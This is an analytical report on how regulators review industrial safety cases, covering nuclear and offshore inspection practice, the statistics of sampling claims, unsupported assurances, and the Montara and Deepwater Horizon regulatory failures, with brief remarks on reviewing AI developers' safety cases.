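In its guide, ONR asks inspectors to consider their expectations but does not tell them to list these in writing. A written list seems wise, since people easily come to believe they expected what they have just read. The method also depends on the reviewer's experience. Someone who has never seen a fire heat a tank may leave that hazard off the list, and the comparison will then not reveal if the safety case omits it too.

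### Relevant good practice and its limits

Much of what an inspector expects comes from relevant good practice, which also spares the inspector most of the analysis. Suppose an operator fits a vessel with a relief valve designed to a standard that regulators have accepted for years. The reviewer only has to check that the standard covers this vessel and this liquid, that the operator used the right figures, and that the valve matches the result. Checking the design from scratch would require modelling the fire, the boiling liquid and the flow through the valve. The engineers who wrote the standard did the difficult analysis, and years of use have tested it.

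For nuclear safety, ONR's inspectors find most of this practice in the Safety Assessment Principles and the technical guides beneath them. Dallas asks inspectors to state explicitly how far a case meets the relevant practice, not just remark that it meets the intent of the principles. Operators are free to choose another solution, but the reviewer then has to judge it on its merits instead of checking it against established practice.

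New technology causes the same loss on a larger scale. Good practice fits the circumstances in which engineers developed it, and Dallas treats it as only a starting point outside them. A standard for steel pipes may rest on decades of records about how steel corrodes. If an operator proposes a plastic composite instead, those records are of little use, and the reviewer may not know which other assumptions in the standard no longer hold. This probably helps explain why HSE takes so long to assess novel designs.

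Most new designs include some familiar parts. A new type of reactor, for example, still has ordinary cables and cooling pumps, which a reviewer can judge against existing practice to save time for the parts that are new. But the new design may expose familiar parts to unfamiliar conditions, so the reviewer still has to check whether a pump will run hotter or start more often than usual. AI developers have hardly any settled practice to compare against, so reviewers of their safety cases can seldom save time this way.

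### How well reviewers find flaws

There is little research on how well people detect errors in safety cases. Habli and colleagues say the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, and attribute this partly to a lack of controlled studies, secrecy and the cost of the work.

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) is a small study of three real safety cases that readers could follow without specialist knowledge. Two members of the research team read each case independently, marked reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on which findings were genuine fallacies. The column for fallacies that both readers found is calculated from their totals.

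| Safety case | Pages examined | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical spacing between aircraft in Europe | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Swiss store for radioactive waste | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management across all European airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two reviewers eventually agreed on 45 fallacies, but both had noticed only eight of them. The overlap is small partly because the first case used one faulty inference 15 times, and reviewer B marked every instance while reviewer A stopped after the first few. Even if that inference is counted once, the overlap is only five out of 31. Each reviewer also found two instances of misleading language in the first case, with no passage in common.

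These numbers come from two readers who both helped write the paper, and nobody knew in advance how many flaws there were to find. A bad argument also does not prove that a system is unsafe. Still, the result suggests that a second reader adds a good deal, and that a regulator that gives each topic to one specialist should expect to miss some flaws.

The team then compared five general lists of fallacies, left out those unlikely to appear in engineering documents, and arrived at 33 in eight groups. "Arguing from ignorance" means citing a lack of evidence for further hazards without describing any search for them. "Fallacious composition" means inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are, as when someone checks the gas detector and the valve but not the two together. Both reviewers found this in the third case, where the argument covered each region of airspace separately but did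 not cover a controller handing an aircraft over to the next region.

A reviewer without training in logic could use the taxonomy as a checklist. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers, some with the taxonomy and some without, would mark the arguments they thought fallacious. The taxonomy should help most with faults of reasoning in the text. It also covers the omission of key evidence, but a reviewer usually needs knowledge of the plant to recognise that evidence is missing.

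### When experts calculate the same risk

The ASSURANCE teams had a different task, which was to produce their own analyses. The store held up to 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia in one large tank and up to 1,000 tonnes under pressure in ten smaller ones. Each of the seven teams used its own methods to identify the hazards. All of them found the most important ones, but their detailed lists differed substantially. The teams also agreed on a common set of accidents so that the project could compare their estimates directly.

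Six of the teams estimated how often each of these accidents would happen. The highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 12 for the rupture of a certain four-inch pipe, and by a factor of about 25,000 for a failed connection between a lorry and its unloading arm. For pipelines, Lauridsen and colleagues traced the spread to different assumptions about pipe length and hours of use, and to different databases of past failures. The teams still largely agreed on which accidents were most likely, and all six put the catastrophic rupture of a lorry's tank among the least likely.

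The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before each accident could happen, instead of calculating frequencies, and its ranking was quite different. Lauridsen and colleagues thought that such a count means little without a judgement of how good each barrier is.

These results limit what a reviewer can learn by repeating a calculation. If an operator estimates one accident in a million years and the regulator's specialist estimates one in 10,000 years, the difference alone does not show who is wrong, because competent teams with the same documents have disagreed by more than that. Comparing assumptions line by line, as the project did afterwards, is more useful. An operator's ranking of its hazards may deserve more trust than its absolute figures, and a figure that just meets a numerical target deserves very little trust. The reviewer also cannot rely on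 the margins of error analysts give for their own results. In an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, which Lauridsen and colleagues cite, those margins were much narrower than the spread between teams.

Leveson recalls a conversation with a European regulator who accepted calculated probabilities because the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how they could tell whether the results were reasonable if they did not understand the designs, he had no answer.

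### Leveson's objection: confirmation bias

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examined safety cases during the debate that followed Deepwater Horizon, and Leveson became their best-known critic. Her central objection is confirmation bias. A team whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount the rest. In a 2014 post, Leveson blamed this bias for errors in most of the published cases she had seen. She argued that reviewers have the same bias, so they will not reliably correct the authors. She concluded that enforcing rules drawn from past experience would work better than judging each operator's argument separately.

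Several people who work with safety cases accept the first part of this. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research which found that producing a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli and colleagues call the objection credible. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo those of the Nimrod review.

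The dispute is mainly about the reviewers and the alternative. Wilkinson answers that British and Australian offshore regulators emphasize rigorous challenge because authors are biased, and he complains that Leveson says too little about the role of an effective regulator. He describes the regulators' intentions fairly, but he does not answer her claim that reviewers are biased too unless something in the way they work counteracts it. One contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a related discussion on the same mailing list, saw no systematic bias among the assessors he respected. His impression is weak evidence, because people are poor at noticing this bias in themselves and their colleagues.

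Leveson also argued that a prescribed process avoids this bias, since an engineer who follows required steps does not choose which evidence to show the regulator. Another participant in the 2014 exchange replied that the bias is a natural human failing and affects every form of regulation. He seems to be right about any step that takes judgement. A rule can require a company to carry out a hazard analysis, but an engineer who believes the plant is safe may still stop looking for hazards too early. Leveson's point is stronger for a check such as measuring the thickness of a pipe, because the rule leaves the engineer little to choose.

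Like Cullen, Wilkinson thinks that rules alone could not keep up with offshore technology. Leveson had cited the American nuclear submarine programme as a success without safety cases. Wilkinson replied that the navy runs a few classes of similar boats, whereas the North Sea has many companies and hardly any identical platforms. Accident statistics do not show which approach is safer. Leveson pointed out that civil aviation has an excellent record under prescriptive rules, but aviation differs from offshore drilling in many other ways. Wilkinson found no support for her statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases, and conceded that there were few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work.

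Reviewers can counteract the bias by forming their own expectations before they read the operator's case. Leveson's work suggests going further and trying to show that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues credit her with the idea and applied it to DeepMind's case. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against trusting parts of the original, such as its reliance on human oversight. The whole review took about four person-months. A regulator with dozens of cases to assess could do this only for the few claims that matter most.

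## Sampling: choosing what to read

Few reviewers can spend four person-months on a single safety case. Dallas tells ONR's inspectors that it is "seldom possible or necessary" to assess a whole submission, and offshore regulators also read selectively. Reviewers can only draw conclusions about the unread part from the part they read, so the reliability of those conclusions depends heavily on how they chose what to read.

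### How ONR's inspectors choose

The inspector first decides whether to assess a submission at all, which usually depends on how much it matters for safety. If the inspector goes ahead, Dallas recommends a broad look at the highest-level claims and arguments. Most of the detailed reading should then go to areas that are highly significant, novel or very uncertain, because a weakness there could be serious. The inspector may also sample some less significant areas.

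In what Dallas calls "deep thin slice" sampling, the inspector picks a narrow field and examines several detailed matters within it, following them through several layers of references if necessary. In the propane tank example, a reviewer might follow the claim that the inlet valve closes in ten seconds. The safety case cites a test report, which cites a year of monthly records. The records might show that technicians always timed the valve with the pump switched off, a detail missing from the test report. The valve may close more slowly when the pump is running.

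When time is short, Dallas wants inspectors to take fewer samples and examine each one just as deeply. This probably finds more flaws than reading more samples quickly. A reviewer who spends half as long on each claim can cover twice as many, and would be about equally likely to find a flaw if the chance of noticing each flaw also halved. But that chance probably falls by more than half, because some flaws are only visible in the bottom layer of evidence, which a hurried reader never reaches. Dallas gives another reason for depth, which is that others may challenge the inspector's judgement years later.

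Inspectors plan their samples in advance but can change them as they learn more. When they visit a plant, they should normally choose the samples themselves. If the operator has to choose for some overriding reason, inspectors must make sure it cannot pick favourable ones.

ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Civil Engineering for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) shows how an inspector sampled a Chinese reactor design proposed for Britain. The inspector first chose three structures: the fuel building, which contains the pond for spent fuel; the internal containment, a concrete barrier around the reactor; and the common raft, a foundation that supports several buildings. The fuel building also represented the other main buildings on the raft. The designers had used similar concrete structures and methods of analysis for all of them, so a sound analysis of the fuel building should give some confidence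 in the analysis of the others.

The inspector then noticed that the three structures had too much in common. All of them depended on the same raft, were set fairly shallow in the ground and belonged to the highest safety class. Reviewing only these three would not have revealed a faulty method for analysing deeper buildings or buildings on their own foundations. ONR therefore added to the sample an auxiliary building next to the raft, a pair of joined diesel generator buildings set deeper relative to their size, and a simpler access building of a lower class. For deliberate aircraft impact, the inspector examined every structure that provided protection, rather than a sample.

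Choosing structures for their differences makes sense, since reviewing another building like the fuel building would have added little. But this approach tests the designers' methods better than it tests how carefully they applied them. An engineer could use a sound method but enter the wrong load for one of the unreviewed buildings, and reviewing the fuel building would not reveal the mistake.

ONR's *Step 2 assessment of Fuel and Core* (2024) for the Rolls-Royce small reactor concentrated on features that differ from those of larger reactors of the same type, and on areas with the highest development risk or the lowest safety margins. Unusually, the design controls the nuclear reaction with rods alone, without boron dissolved in the cooling water. The inspector found four areas less mature than the rest of the case. Two of them, the concentration of power in parts of the core and the corrosion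 of fuel in an unusual water chemistry, are closely related to the novel features. The targeting seems to have worked, though an inspector who looks hardest at novel features will naturally find most of the problems there.

### Offshore practice

HSE's assessors worked in a similar way on the first offshore cases. *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases* (Brighton, Feamley and Brearley, 1995) describes how the assessors checked whether the steps of the argument fitted together, from the description of the plant to the measures for reducing risk. They then tested the quality of the work in selected areas, such as those where risks were relatively high or the operator was trying something new.

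The current British offshore procedure gives specialists less freedom than ONR's inspectors have. Under the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021), an assessment manager's instructions set the scope of the assessment, and specialists must keep to it. They do not have to reassess information the regulator has already accepted.

This rule saves a great deal of repetition, but if the original assessors read only part of the case, the accepted information includes claims that none of them examined closely. Since acceptance does not expire, a claim they did not read could go decades without an outside reader. Operators submit a summary of each five-yearly review, but the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019) states that the regulator neither accepts nor assesses these reviews. It acknowledges the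 summary and considers it for inspection.

In Australia, NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) sets a minimum. Assessors must examine certain matters in detail every time, including how the operator identified its major hazards and which controls it regards as critical. For a new case or a five-yearly revision, they normally also choose three or more topics for detailed assessment, at least two of which concern specific major accidents where possible. They choose topics by level of risk, uncertainty and novelty, and by what earlier assessments, inspections and investigations found. Such a minimum makes it harder for a busy regulator to cut its reading unnoticed.

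HSE has also tried something close to ONR's deep slices. *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (Potter and Holroyd, 2017) describes a pilot in which specialists from several disciplines read an installation's safety case and related documents. They typically met twice, led by an experienced inspector, and agreed on two or three issues to pursue. They looked for possible severe accidents specific to that installation, preferably ones where the operator's reasoning seemed to have a gap. Inspectors then examined what might start the accident, the equipment meant to stop it, and the checks on that equipment.

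Potter and Holroyd illustrate the need for this with the drilling rig Interocean 2, which sank during a move at about the time of the Piper Alpha disaster. The analysis of its stability had assumed the kind of damage a ship collision might cause. In the accident, the rig lost its towline, and shifting cargo then sheared off deck vents that led to a very large central space. To find the problem, a reader would have had to start from the ways this particular rig could flood, because every figure in the collision analysis could have been correct.

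### What a sample of 40 claims can find

Suppose that a safety case contains 400 claims, four of them seriously flawed, and the reviewer has time to examine 40. If the reviewer picks the 40 at random, the chance that they include at least one flawed claim is

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of claims, D the number of flawed ones, n the number the reviewer reads, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b items from a. With these figures, the fraction is the chance that all four flawed claims fall among the 360 the reviewer does not read:

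1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × 358/398 × 357/397) = 0.34

The reviewer may also read a flawed claim without noticing the flaw. If they notice it with probability 0.6, the chance that they read any particular flawed claim and notice its flaw is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. The chance of finding at least one of the four flaws is then about 1 − 0.94⁴, or 22 per cent.

Suppose the reviewer picks 40 claims at random from the 80 ranked most significant for safety. The chance of finding a flaw then depends on whether the flaws are among those 80.

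| Where the 40 claims come from | Flaws in that group | Chance of reading a flawed claim | Chance of noticing a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 claims | 4 | 34% | 22% |
| The 80 ranked most significant | 3 | 88% | 66% |
| The 80 ranked most significant | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A good ranking triples the chance of noticing a flaw. A reviewer who chose claims at random would have to read 211 of the 400 for a 95 per cent chance of including a flawed one. Regulators are therefore right to target their reading. But if the ranking is bad, a reviewer can read 40 claims carefully and have no chance of finding a flaw.

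These figures are for finding at least one flaw, but the installation may not be safe until the operator corrects all four. Even with the good ranking, the reviewer finds on average only 0.9 of the four. Reading everything would not solve the problem, because a reader who notices each flaw with probability 0.6 has a 13 per cent chance of noticing all four.

### Who supplies the ranking

The operator supplies much of the information that a regulator uses to choose what to read. ONR's *LC 14*, a 2026 guide to inspecting how nuclear companies produce their safety cases, expects each company to categorise its safety documents by significance. The category determines how much the company checks a document and whether it goes to the company's nuclear safety committee. ONR's inspectors can depart from these categories when they choose what to read, but they learn about the plant largely from the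 same documents.

A ranking can go wrong even if the operator is honest. Suppose an engineer calculates that a pipe is 1,000 times less likely to burst than it really is. If the operator ranks its claims by calculated risk, this mistake moves the pipe far down the list, and the reviewer is unlikely to read the calculation.

ONR guards against this by telling companies to categorise documents by potential hazard instead of calculated risk. They must include any hazard that would arise if the work were badly conceived or carried out. The pipe would then be ranked by what could happen if it burst, however unlikely the engineer thinks that is. This is a considerable improvement, but the ranking still depends on someone judging the consequences correctly.

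Reviewers can also use information from outside the case. The guide advises inspectors to find out about a company's past problems with safety cases and let any persistent ones influence what they examine. NOPSEMA uses earlier inspections for the same purpose. A regulator that has watched a company for ten years should be able to rank the company's claims better than a new regulator, which has no such record.

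Ranking the claims in a safety case doesn't help a reviewer find a hazard that the operator left out, because there is no claim about it to sample. Brighton and colleagues found that offshore safety cases often overlooked explosions of hydrogen from batteries or acetylene from gas cylinders, and sometimes missed the explosive mist that oil can form when it leaks under pressure.

Besides comparing the case with their own expectations, reviewers can examine how the operator looked for hazards. HSE expects operators to identify hazards systematically, normally in consultation with the workforce, and a reviewer can judge whether the people involved knew the plant and considered all its activities. A thorough process can still miss hazards, but examining it gives the reviewer some evidence of whether the operator's list is complete.

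### What a clean sample shows

Dallas advises that three or four samples are generally enough for most inspection purposes. On site, inspectors test whether the plant and its staff match what the documents claim. An inspector might pull four records of plant modifications and check whether engineers followed the company's procedure each time.

By ordinary statistics, four is very few. If a fraction p of the records is defective, the chance that four random ones are all clean is (1 − p)⁴. The highest defect rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

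(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

If an inspector samples four records and finds no defects, up to about half of all the records could therefore still be defective. If the inspector notices a defect only six times in ten, up to 88 per cent could be. Larger samples lower these limits, but even if 40 claims sampled from 400 all appear clean, up to about 27 of the 400 could still be flawed.

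ONR's inspectors do not choose records at random, so these figures do not apply exactly. Four clean records from the most troublesome part of a plant may be more reassuring than four random ones, if the inspector knows which part that is. But an inspector cannot infer much about the remaining records from so few without another assumption. Dallas assumes that a weakness is "most unlikely to be an isolated case", and so tells inspectors to pursue any they find.

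### Do flaws share a cause?

This assumption rests on the idea that flaws come from the way an organisation works. If engineers misunderstand a procedure, or a department uses unsuitable software, the same fault will turn up in many places. Reviewers can then test the organisation by reading a small sample of its documents.

One defective record can be much stronger evidence of a wider problem than several clean records are against it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies have a sound process, with 1 per cent of their records defective, and the other half have a poor one, with 30 per cent defective. An inspector who doesn't know which kind of company this is picks one record and finds a defect. The probability that the company has a poor process rises from 50 to 97 per cent. If the inspector instead finds four clean records, that probability falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

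The value of a small sample depends on how much companies differ and how widely their faults spread. If every company had the same 1 per cent defect rate and the defects were unrelated, a reviewer who found one bad record would learn nothing about the other records. A random sample of four records has a 94 per cent chance of including one with a fault that affects half of all records. The chance falls to 34 per cent if the fault affects one record in ten, and to about 4 per cent if it affects one in 100.

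ONR's procedure also lets inspectors test the assumption whenever they find a weakness. Dallas recommends taking further samples and checking them for that weakness alone, which is much quicker than a full examination. Suppose an inspector finds an error in one relief valve calculation and checks 20 others at random for the same error. If all 20 are clean, it is unlikely that more than about 14 per cent of the calculations contain the error, and the inspector has some reason to treat it as isolated.

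There is good evidence that some flaws in safety cases share a cause. Brighton and colleagues found that drilling rig owners had widely used one method of estimating explosion pressure. The method was valid only for light panels that give way at less than 20 millibars, but some had applied it to bulkheads they expected to fail at 200 to 400 millibars. Several analyses of production platforms had left out small obstacles such as pipework and cable trays, which make an explosion more violent. In one example, a model that included them predicted 3 bar, while a simpler method predicted 0.5 bar. An assessor who understood either mistake would know to look for it in every later case.

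HSE likewise identified several generic issues during the first wave. It also found that the equipment that separates gas from drilling mud did not meet British standards on two types of drilling rig. In the small study by Greenwell and colleagues, 15 of the 29 fallacies in one safety case repeated a single faulty inference.

This evidence probably exaggerates how common shared causes are. Reviewers who have seen a fault before will look for it again, so they are more likely to find recurring faults than isolated ones. An isolated error in an unread section isn't counted unless it later causes trouble. Even in the case Greenwell's team studied, the other 14 fallacies did not repeat that inference.

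Even a good organisation can make isolated errors that could be serious. An engineer might type 58 millimetres instead of 85 for the opening of one relief valve, or a late design change might reach every drawing except one. If a company is good at removing systematic faults, a larger share of its remaining flaws will probably be isolated, so the assumption may be least reliable for the best operators.

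In the example of 400 claims, if the four flaws share a cause, a reviewer who notices one can search for the others, so the 66 per cent in the table is roughly the chance of finding all four. If the flaws are unrelated, noticing one doesn't help the reviewer find the other three, and the reviewer has no chance of finding the one outside the top 80. The reviewer does the same work either way, and may not be able to tell whether the flaws are related until after the follow-up search.

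ONR's reports differ in how far they generalise from their samples. In its assessment of fires, floods and other internal hazards for the UK HPR1000, ONR concluded that the evidence was sufficient "for the sample areas assessed". The designers had addressed significant shortfalls in the highest-risk areas, and ONR judged that the remaining shortfalls did not undermine its conclusions. The civil engineering inspector went further, concluding from the sample that the documents presented an adequate safety case for the generic design, though the inspector left 22 matters for a future operator to resolve. The broader conclusion is more useful to whoever decides whether to approve the reactor, but it depends more on the unread analyses being as good as the ones the inspector read.

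### How financial auditors sample

Auditors checking a company with a million invoices face a similar problem and have more formal rules for it. Under ISA 530, the international auditing standard on sampling, every item must have some chance of selection. The auditor decides in advance how much error is tolerable and uses the errors in the sample to estimate the error in the whole set of accounts.

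Suppose an auditor has £10 million of invoices to check and can tolerate £500,000 of overstatement. In one common method, an invoice's chance of selection is proportional to its value. To be 95 per cent confident that overstatement is below the limit, the auditor needs to check about 3 × £10 million / £500,000, or 60 items, and find no errors. The 3 comes from the same 5 per cent threshold used in the calculation for four records.

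When auditors pick items because they are large or look suspicious, auditing standards do not count this as sampling and do not allow them to project the result onto the remaining items. By this definition, much of what safety regulators call sampling is not sampling. An inspector who reads the 40 most worrying of 400 claims needs engineering judgement to conclude anything about the other 360.

Auditors and ONR largely agree about what to do when they find an error. An auditor may treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that it isn't representative of the rest of the material. They differ more when they find no errors. An auditor can then calculate how much error might remain, while an ONR inspector has to use judgment.

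A safety regulator could not simply adopt the auditors' method. Financial errors add up, so an auditor can accept many small ones as long as the total stays below a limit. But a single flawed claim about a relief valve can be enough to destroy a platform, so a regulator can tolerate almost no such flaws. With a tolerance that low, a reviewer who samples at random has to read more than half the case, as with the 211 claims.

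A mixed sample would be easier to adopt. The reviewer could take 30 claims from the top 80 and choose the other ten at random from the remaining 320. If three of the four flaws are in the top group, the chance of noticing at least one falls from 66 to 55 per cent. If the ranking is wrong and all four are outside the top group, the chance rises from zero to 7 per cent. For finding rare flaws, the mixed sample is worthwhile only if the reviewer thinks the ranking is more likely to be wrong than right.

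The ten random claims are more useful for detecting widespread faults. If a fault affects a fifth of the lower-ranked claims, ten random ones have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one affected claim. This is probably the best reason for ONR to take some samples from less significant areas. The practice would be stronger if inspectors chose those samples at random, because the operator could not predict them and the inspector could calculate how strongly a clean result counts against a widespread fault.

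Auditors also compare totals with what they would expect, and a reviewer can do the same with some parts of a safety case. Brighton and colleagues recommended comparing the total number of leaks that an existing platform's risk analysis predicts, typically a few a year, with the number the platform has actually had. In some cases this led to higher predictions. The comparison takes little time and covers hundreds of valves and flanges that no assessor could check one by one, but it would not reveal a mistake about a single valve.

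## Questions, assurances and the power to refuse

A reviewer who finds something odd in a sample usually has to ask the operator about it. The operator sometimes answers with a document that settles the matter and sometimes with only an engineer's assurance.

### From a doubt to an answer

Dallas suggests that the operator present its case to the inspector at a meeting, because this quickly shows the inspector how the argument works. The inspector may also pick up the operator's view of which parts matter, so it probably helps to form expectations first. The inspector sends queries while reading, and the operator replies in writing or orally, or asks what would settle the point. Dallas wants inspectors to explain constructively what the law requires but to leave the solution to the operator, which keeps inspectors from later having to judge their own ideas.

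Suppose the reviewer of the propane tank asks whether the two level sensors share a power supply. In a meeting, an engineer says they are on separate circuits, but nobody can find the wiring diagram. If the reviewer takes the engineer's word for it, that is an unsupported assurance, a statement accepted without documentary evidence. Dallas tells inspectors to ask for the evidence if the point is key to their judgement. If there is none, they may still accept the statement, provided they can establish one or more of these points:

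- The matter is not central, so the case would stand without the assurance.
- The statement is straightforward, with little or no room for misunderstanding.
- It is a fact and does not depend on the speaker's opinion.
- The speaker is competent, well informed and authorised to make it, and is not repeating what someone else said.
- ONR's earlier work has already established it.

Read literally, any one of these is enough. The engineer's answer is clear and factual, so it would pass even if the engineer had heard it from a colleague who left years ago. Dallas closes most of this loophole by also requiring the operator to supply evidence if the matter is central, if necessary by repeating the work behind the original statement and recording it. Here, an electrician would have to trace the wiring.

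Much then depends on whether the reviewer recognises what is central. The wiring is central because one blown fuse could disable both sensors, but a reviewer who doesn't notice this will treat the answer as minor and accept it.

Small doubts about minor assurances also add up. If a reviewer accepts 20 assurances and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. The reviewer should expect about one to be false. This may not matter if the case would stand without any of them, but a reviewer who judges each one separately may not notice that several support the same claim.

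When inspectors accept an assurance, Dallas tells them to record it in a letter, an email or the meeting minutes, with the name of the person who gave it. Others can then trace the statement, and the speaker knows that they have formally spoken for the operator. An engineer who expects to be named may well check the wiring before making a claim about it.

HSE has asked for less evidence offshore. In its guide for inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, "demonstrate" means show rather than prove, and information that is convincing on its face should normally be enough. HSE accepts a case on the basis of the document and the operator's clarifications, without verifying either. It therefore treats an intentionally misleading case as a serious contravention, which may deter lying but does not address honest mistakes.

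### What the law can compel

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 allows HSE's inspectors to enter a workplace, demand documents and require people to answer questions. ONR's inspectors have similar powers under the Energy Act 2013.

These powers work best when the reviewer already knows what to look for. An inspector who suspects the wiring can demand the diagram, but no statute makes an engineer volunteer that a contractor rewired the panel in a hurry. Reviewers also depend on cooperation to see a design while it is still easy to change, or to have a specialist spend an afternoon explaining a computer model. A company that resents its regulator can comply with every demand without offering any of this help.

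Outside reviewers whom an AI developer invites to read its safety case have no such powers. They depend on the developer's goodwill for everything, including, in some cases, permission to publish.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known argument for cooperation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion, and most cases should stay there. If the company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings and fines, and can ultimately take away the company's licence. The regulator moves back down once the company cooperates.

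The argument is partly about how regulators get information. If every admission led to a prosecution, managers would tell their staff to admit nothing. If the regulator rewards candour with help and punishes concealment, a company has a reason to report its own faults. But this works only if the company believes that the regulator will move up the pyramid when it has to, because a careless operator has no reason to listen to a regulator that only ever uses persuasion.

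The argument against cooperation is that it leads to regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. This can happen without bribes. Officials who deal with the same few managers every week come to like and trust them, and asking a hard question starts to feel like making an accusation. They also depend on those managers for information, which they could lose by offending them. To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a place in its negotiations.

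### Montara

On 21 August 2009, oil and gas burst from a well at the Montara platform, about 250 kilometres off the north-west coast of Australia. The well flowed for just over ten weeks. In *Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry*, Borthwick (2010) found that the operator, PTTEP Australasia, had not followed sensible oilfield practice, and that its regulator had not been in a position to notice this.

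In Australia, a national safety regulator, NOPSA, assessed offshore safety cases, but separate regulations covered the prevention of blowouts. Under those regulations, the company wrote a management plan for its wells, and the Northern Territory's Department of Resources approved the plan and each drilling programme. This resembled a safety case regime, since the company chose its methods and had to show that they would control the risks. The standard was "good oilfield practice". Until 2004, companies had to meet a list of specific requirements, including placing cement plugs in wells they left temporarily.

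PTTEP Australasia first proposed cement plugs for one of its Montara wells, then asked to use caps that protect the pipe's threads from corrosion. The department had one engineer with the expertise to assess such requests, and he had never heard of these caps being used as the only secondary barrier in a suspended well. He recommended approval without the manufacturer's instructions and without knowing how the company would install, test or remove the caps. He remembered a telephone call about their benefits but had kept no note of it. When the company applied to use caps in the well that later blew out, it received preliminary approval within 30 minutes.

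The commission later asked the manufacturer, which said it did not intend the caps as a barrier against a blowout. The engineer could have asked the same question, and doing so would have taken very little time. A reviewer who doubts an operator's answer can sometimes check it with someone who has less at stake.

The assurance about the caps would have failed ONR's test because it concerned a central matter, it depended partly on opinion, and the engineer did not record it. It then passed up through the department. The director who held the formal power of approval lacked the technical knowledge to assess wells, so he relied on the engineer's memos. The engineer wrote in these that each application satisfied the legal requirements, but meant little more than that the paperwork was in order. The Northern Territory (2010) pointed out in its reply to the commission's draft findings that the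 director had sometimes asked for more information. The two occasions he remembered concerned a seismic survey and an environmental approval, and he had never queried a recommendation about drilling a well.

In July 2009 the department also approved a programme that would leave the well open to the air for at least 36 hours with only one barrier, the cement at the bottom. Regulators in Victoria and Western Australia told the commission that they would probably have refused it. When the rig returned in August, the crew found that one of the two planned caps had never been installed. They removed the other to clean the threads and did not put it back. The cement, which the company had not tested properly, failed 15 hours later.

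Borthwick thought the blowout would probably not have happened if the company had followed its own standards and the practices the department had approved, so he did not call the regulator's failings a direct cause. But he thought two tested barriers would probably have prevented it, and the department could have insisted on them. He found its legal powers largely sufficient, but it had made little use of them.

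Borthwick called the relationship between the company and the department "far too comfortable". Two weeks after the blowout, the engineer wrote in an internal email that "maybe we do get a little lax here", and attributed this to the department's open relationship with the company's key people. The Northern Territory objected that the rig manager, who spoke to the company's staff every day, had also thought them competent. This is a fair defence of the engineer's impression, but also a good reason to ask for evidence, since the company's reputation had misled someone who knew it far better.

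Despite the open relationship, the company was not candid after the accident either. According to Borthwick, it withheld relevant information from both regulators. It acknowledged the extent of its failings only near the end of the public hearing, after the commission had used its compulsory powers.

Borthwick still wanted more contact between regulators and operators. Western Australia's officials attended companies' planning meetings, and he recommended that other regulators do so selectively. NOPSA objected that a regulator that helps to develop a proposal cannot judge it objectively, that attendance blurs the operator's responsibility for its own risks, and that the meetings would take up scarce staff time. Borthwick answered that discussion brings out misunderstandings that never appear in people's documents, as he had seen at his own hearing. Regulators could limit the risk of capture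 by avoiding social contact and by telling operators in writing that attendance did not imply approval.

Borthwick's view is more persuasive if the officials who attend meetings know enough to challenge what they hear. The Northern Territory's engineer had plenty of contact with the company, but he didn't know enough to ask hard questions and wasn't in the habit of asking them. More meetings might only have increased his trust.

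Another of Borthwick's recommendations would help a weak reviewer more. He proposed that applications normally include the manufacturer's instructions, a comparison with standard industry practice, and an account of how the company would install, test and remove each barrier. The reviewer would receive these without having to think to ask for them. Senior people at the operator and the rig owner would also certify each barrier in writing, and the regulator would receive the certificate within 24 hours. The certificate would still be an assurance, but the regulator would know who was responsible for it.

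The Department of Resources, Energy and Tourism's *Final Response to the Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry* confirmed in May 2011 that the Australian government would create a single offshore regulator. The inquiry had made 105 recommendations. The government implemented the 92 it accepted, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Montara Commission of Inquiry*.

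### The Minerals Management Service

The United States did not use safety cases when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010. Its offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, enforced detailed rules, and its inspectors worked through checklists that mostly covered hardware. The rules incorporated about 80 standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which is also the industry's main lobbyist. Operators did not have to run a formal safety management system until after the disaster.

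The agency had detailed rules but still relied on the operators' word. Flournoy, Andreen and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Regulatory Blowout*, a white paper first published in October 2010, that the agency "routinely accepted assurances that a blowout was unlikely". In its environmental assessment, the agency considered spills of no more than 4,600 barrels. The actual spill was about 4.9 million barrels.

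Weaver (2014), in *Offshore Safety in the Wake of the Macondo Disaster*, summarises what the Interior Department's inspector general found when examining the offshore regulator after the disaster. Some operators "shopped around" for an engineer who would approve their request, or waited until an inspector had left before starting work that might break a rule. Operators that had broken a rule certified on a signed form, but not under oath, that they had corrected the problem. The agency recorded 2,298 violations in 2009 and had documented follow-up inspections for only 50 of them, about 2 per cent.

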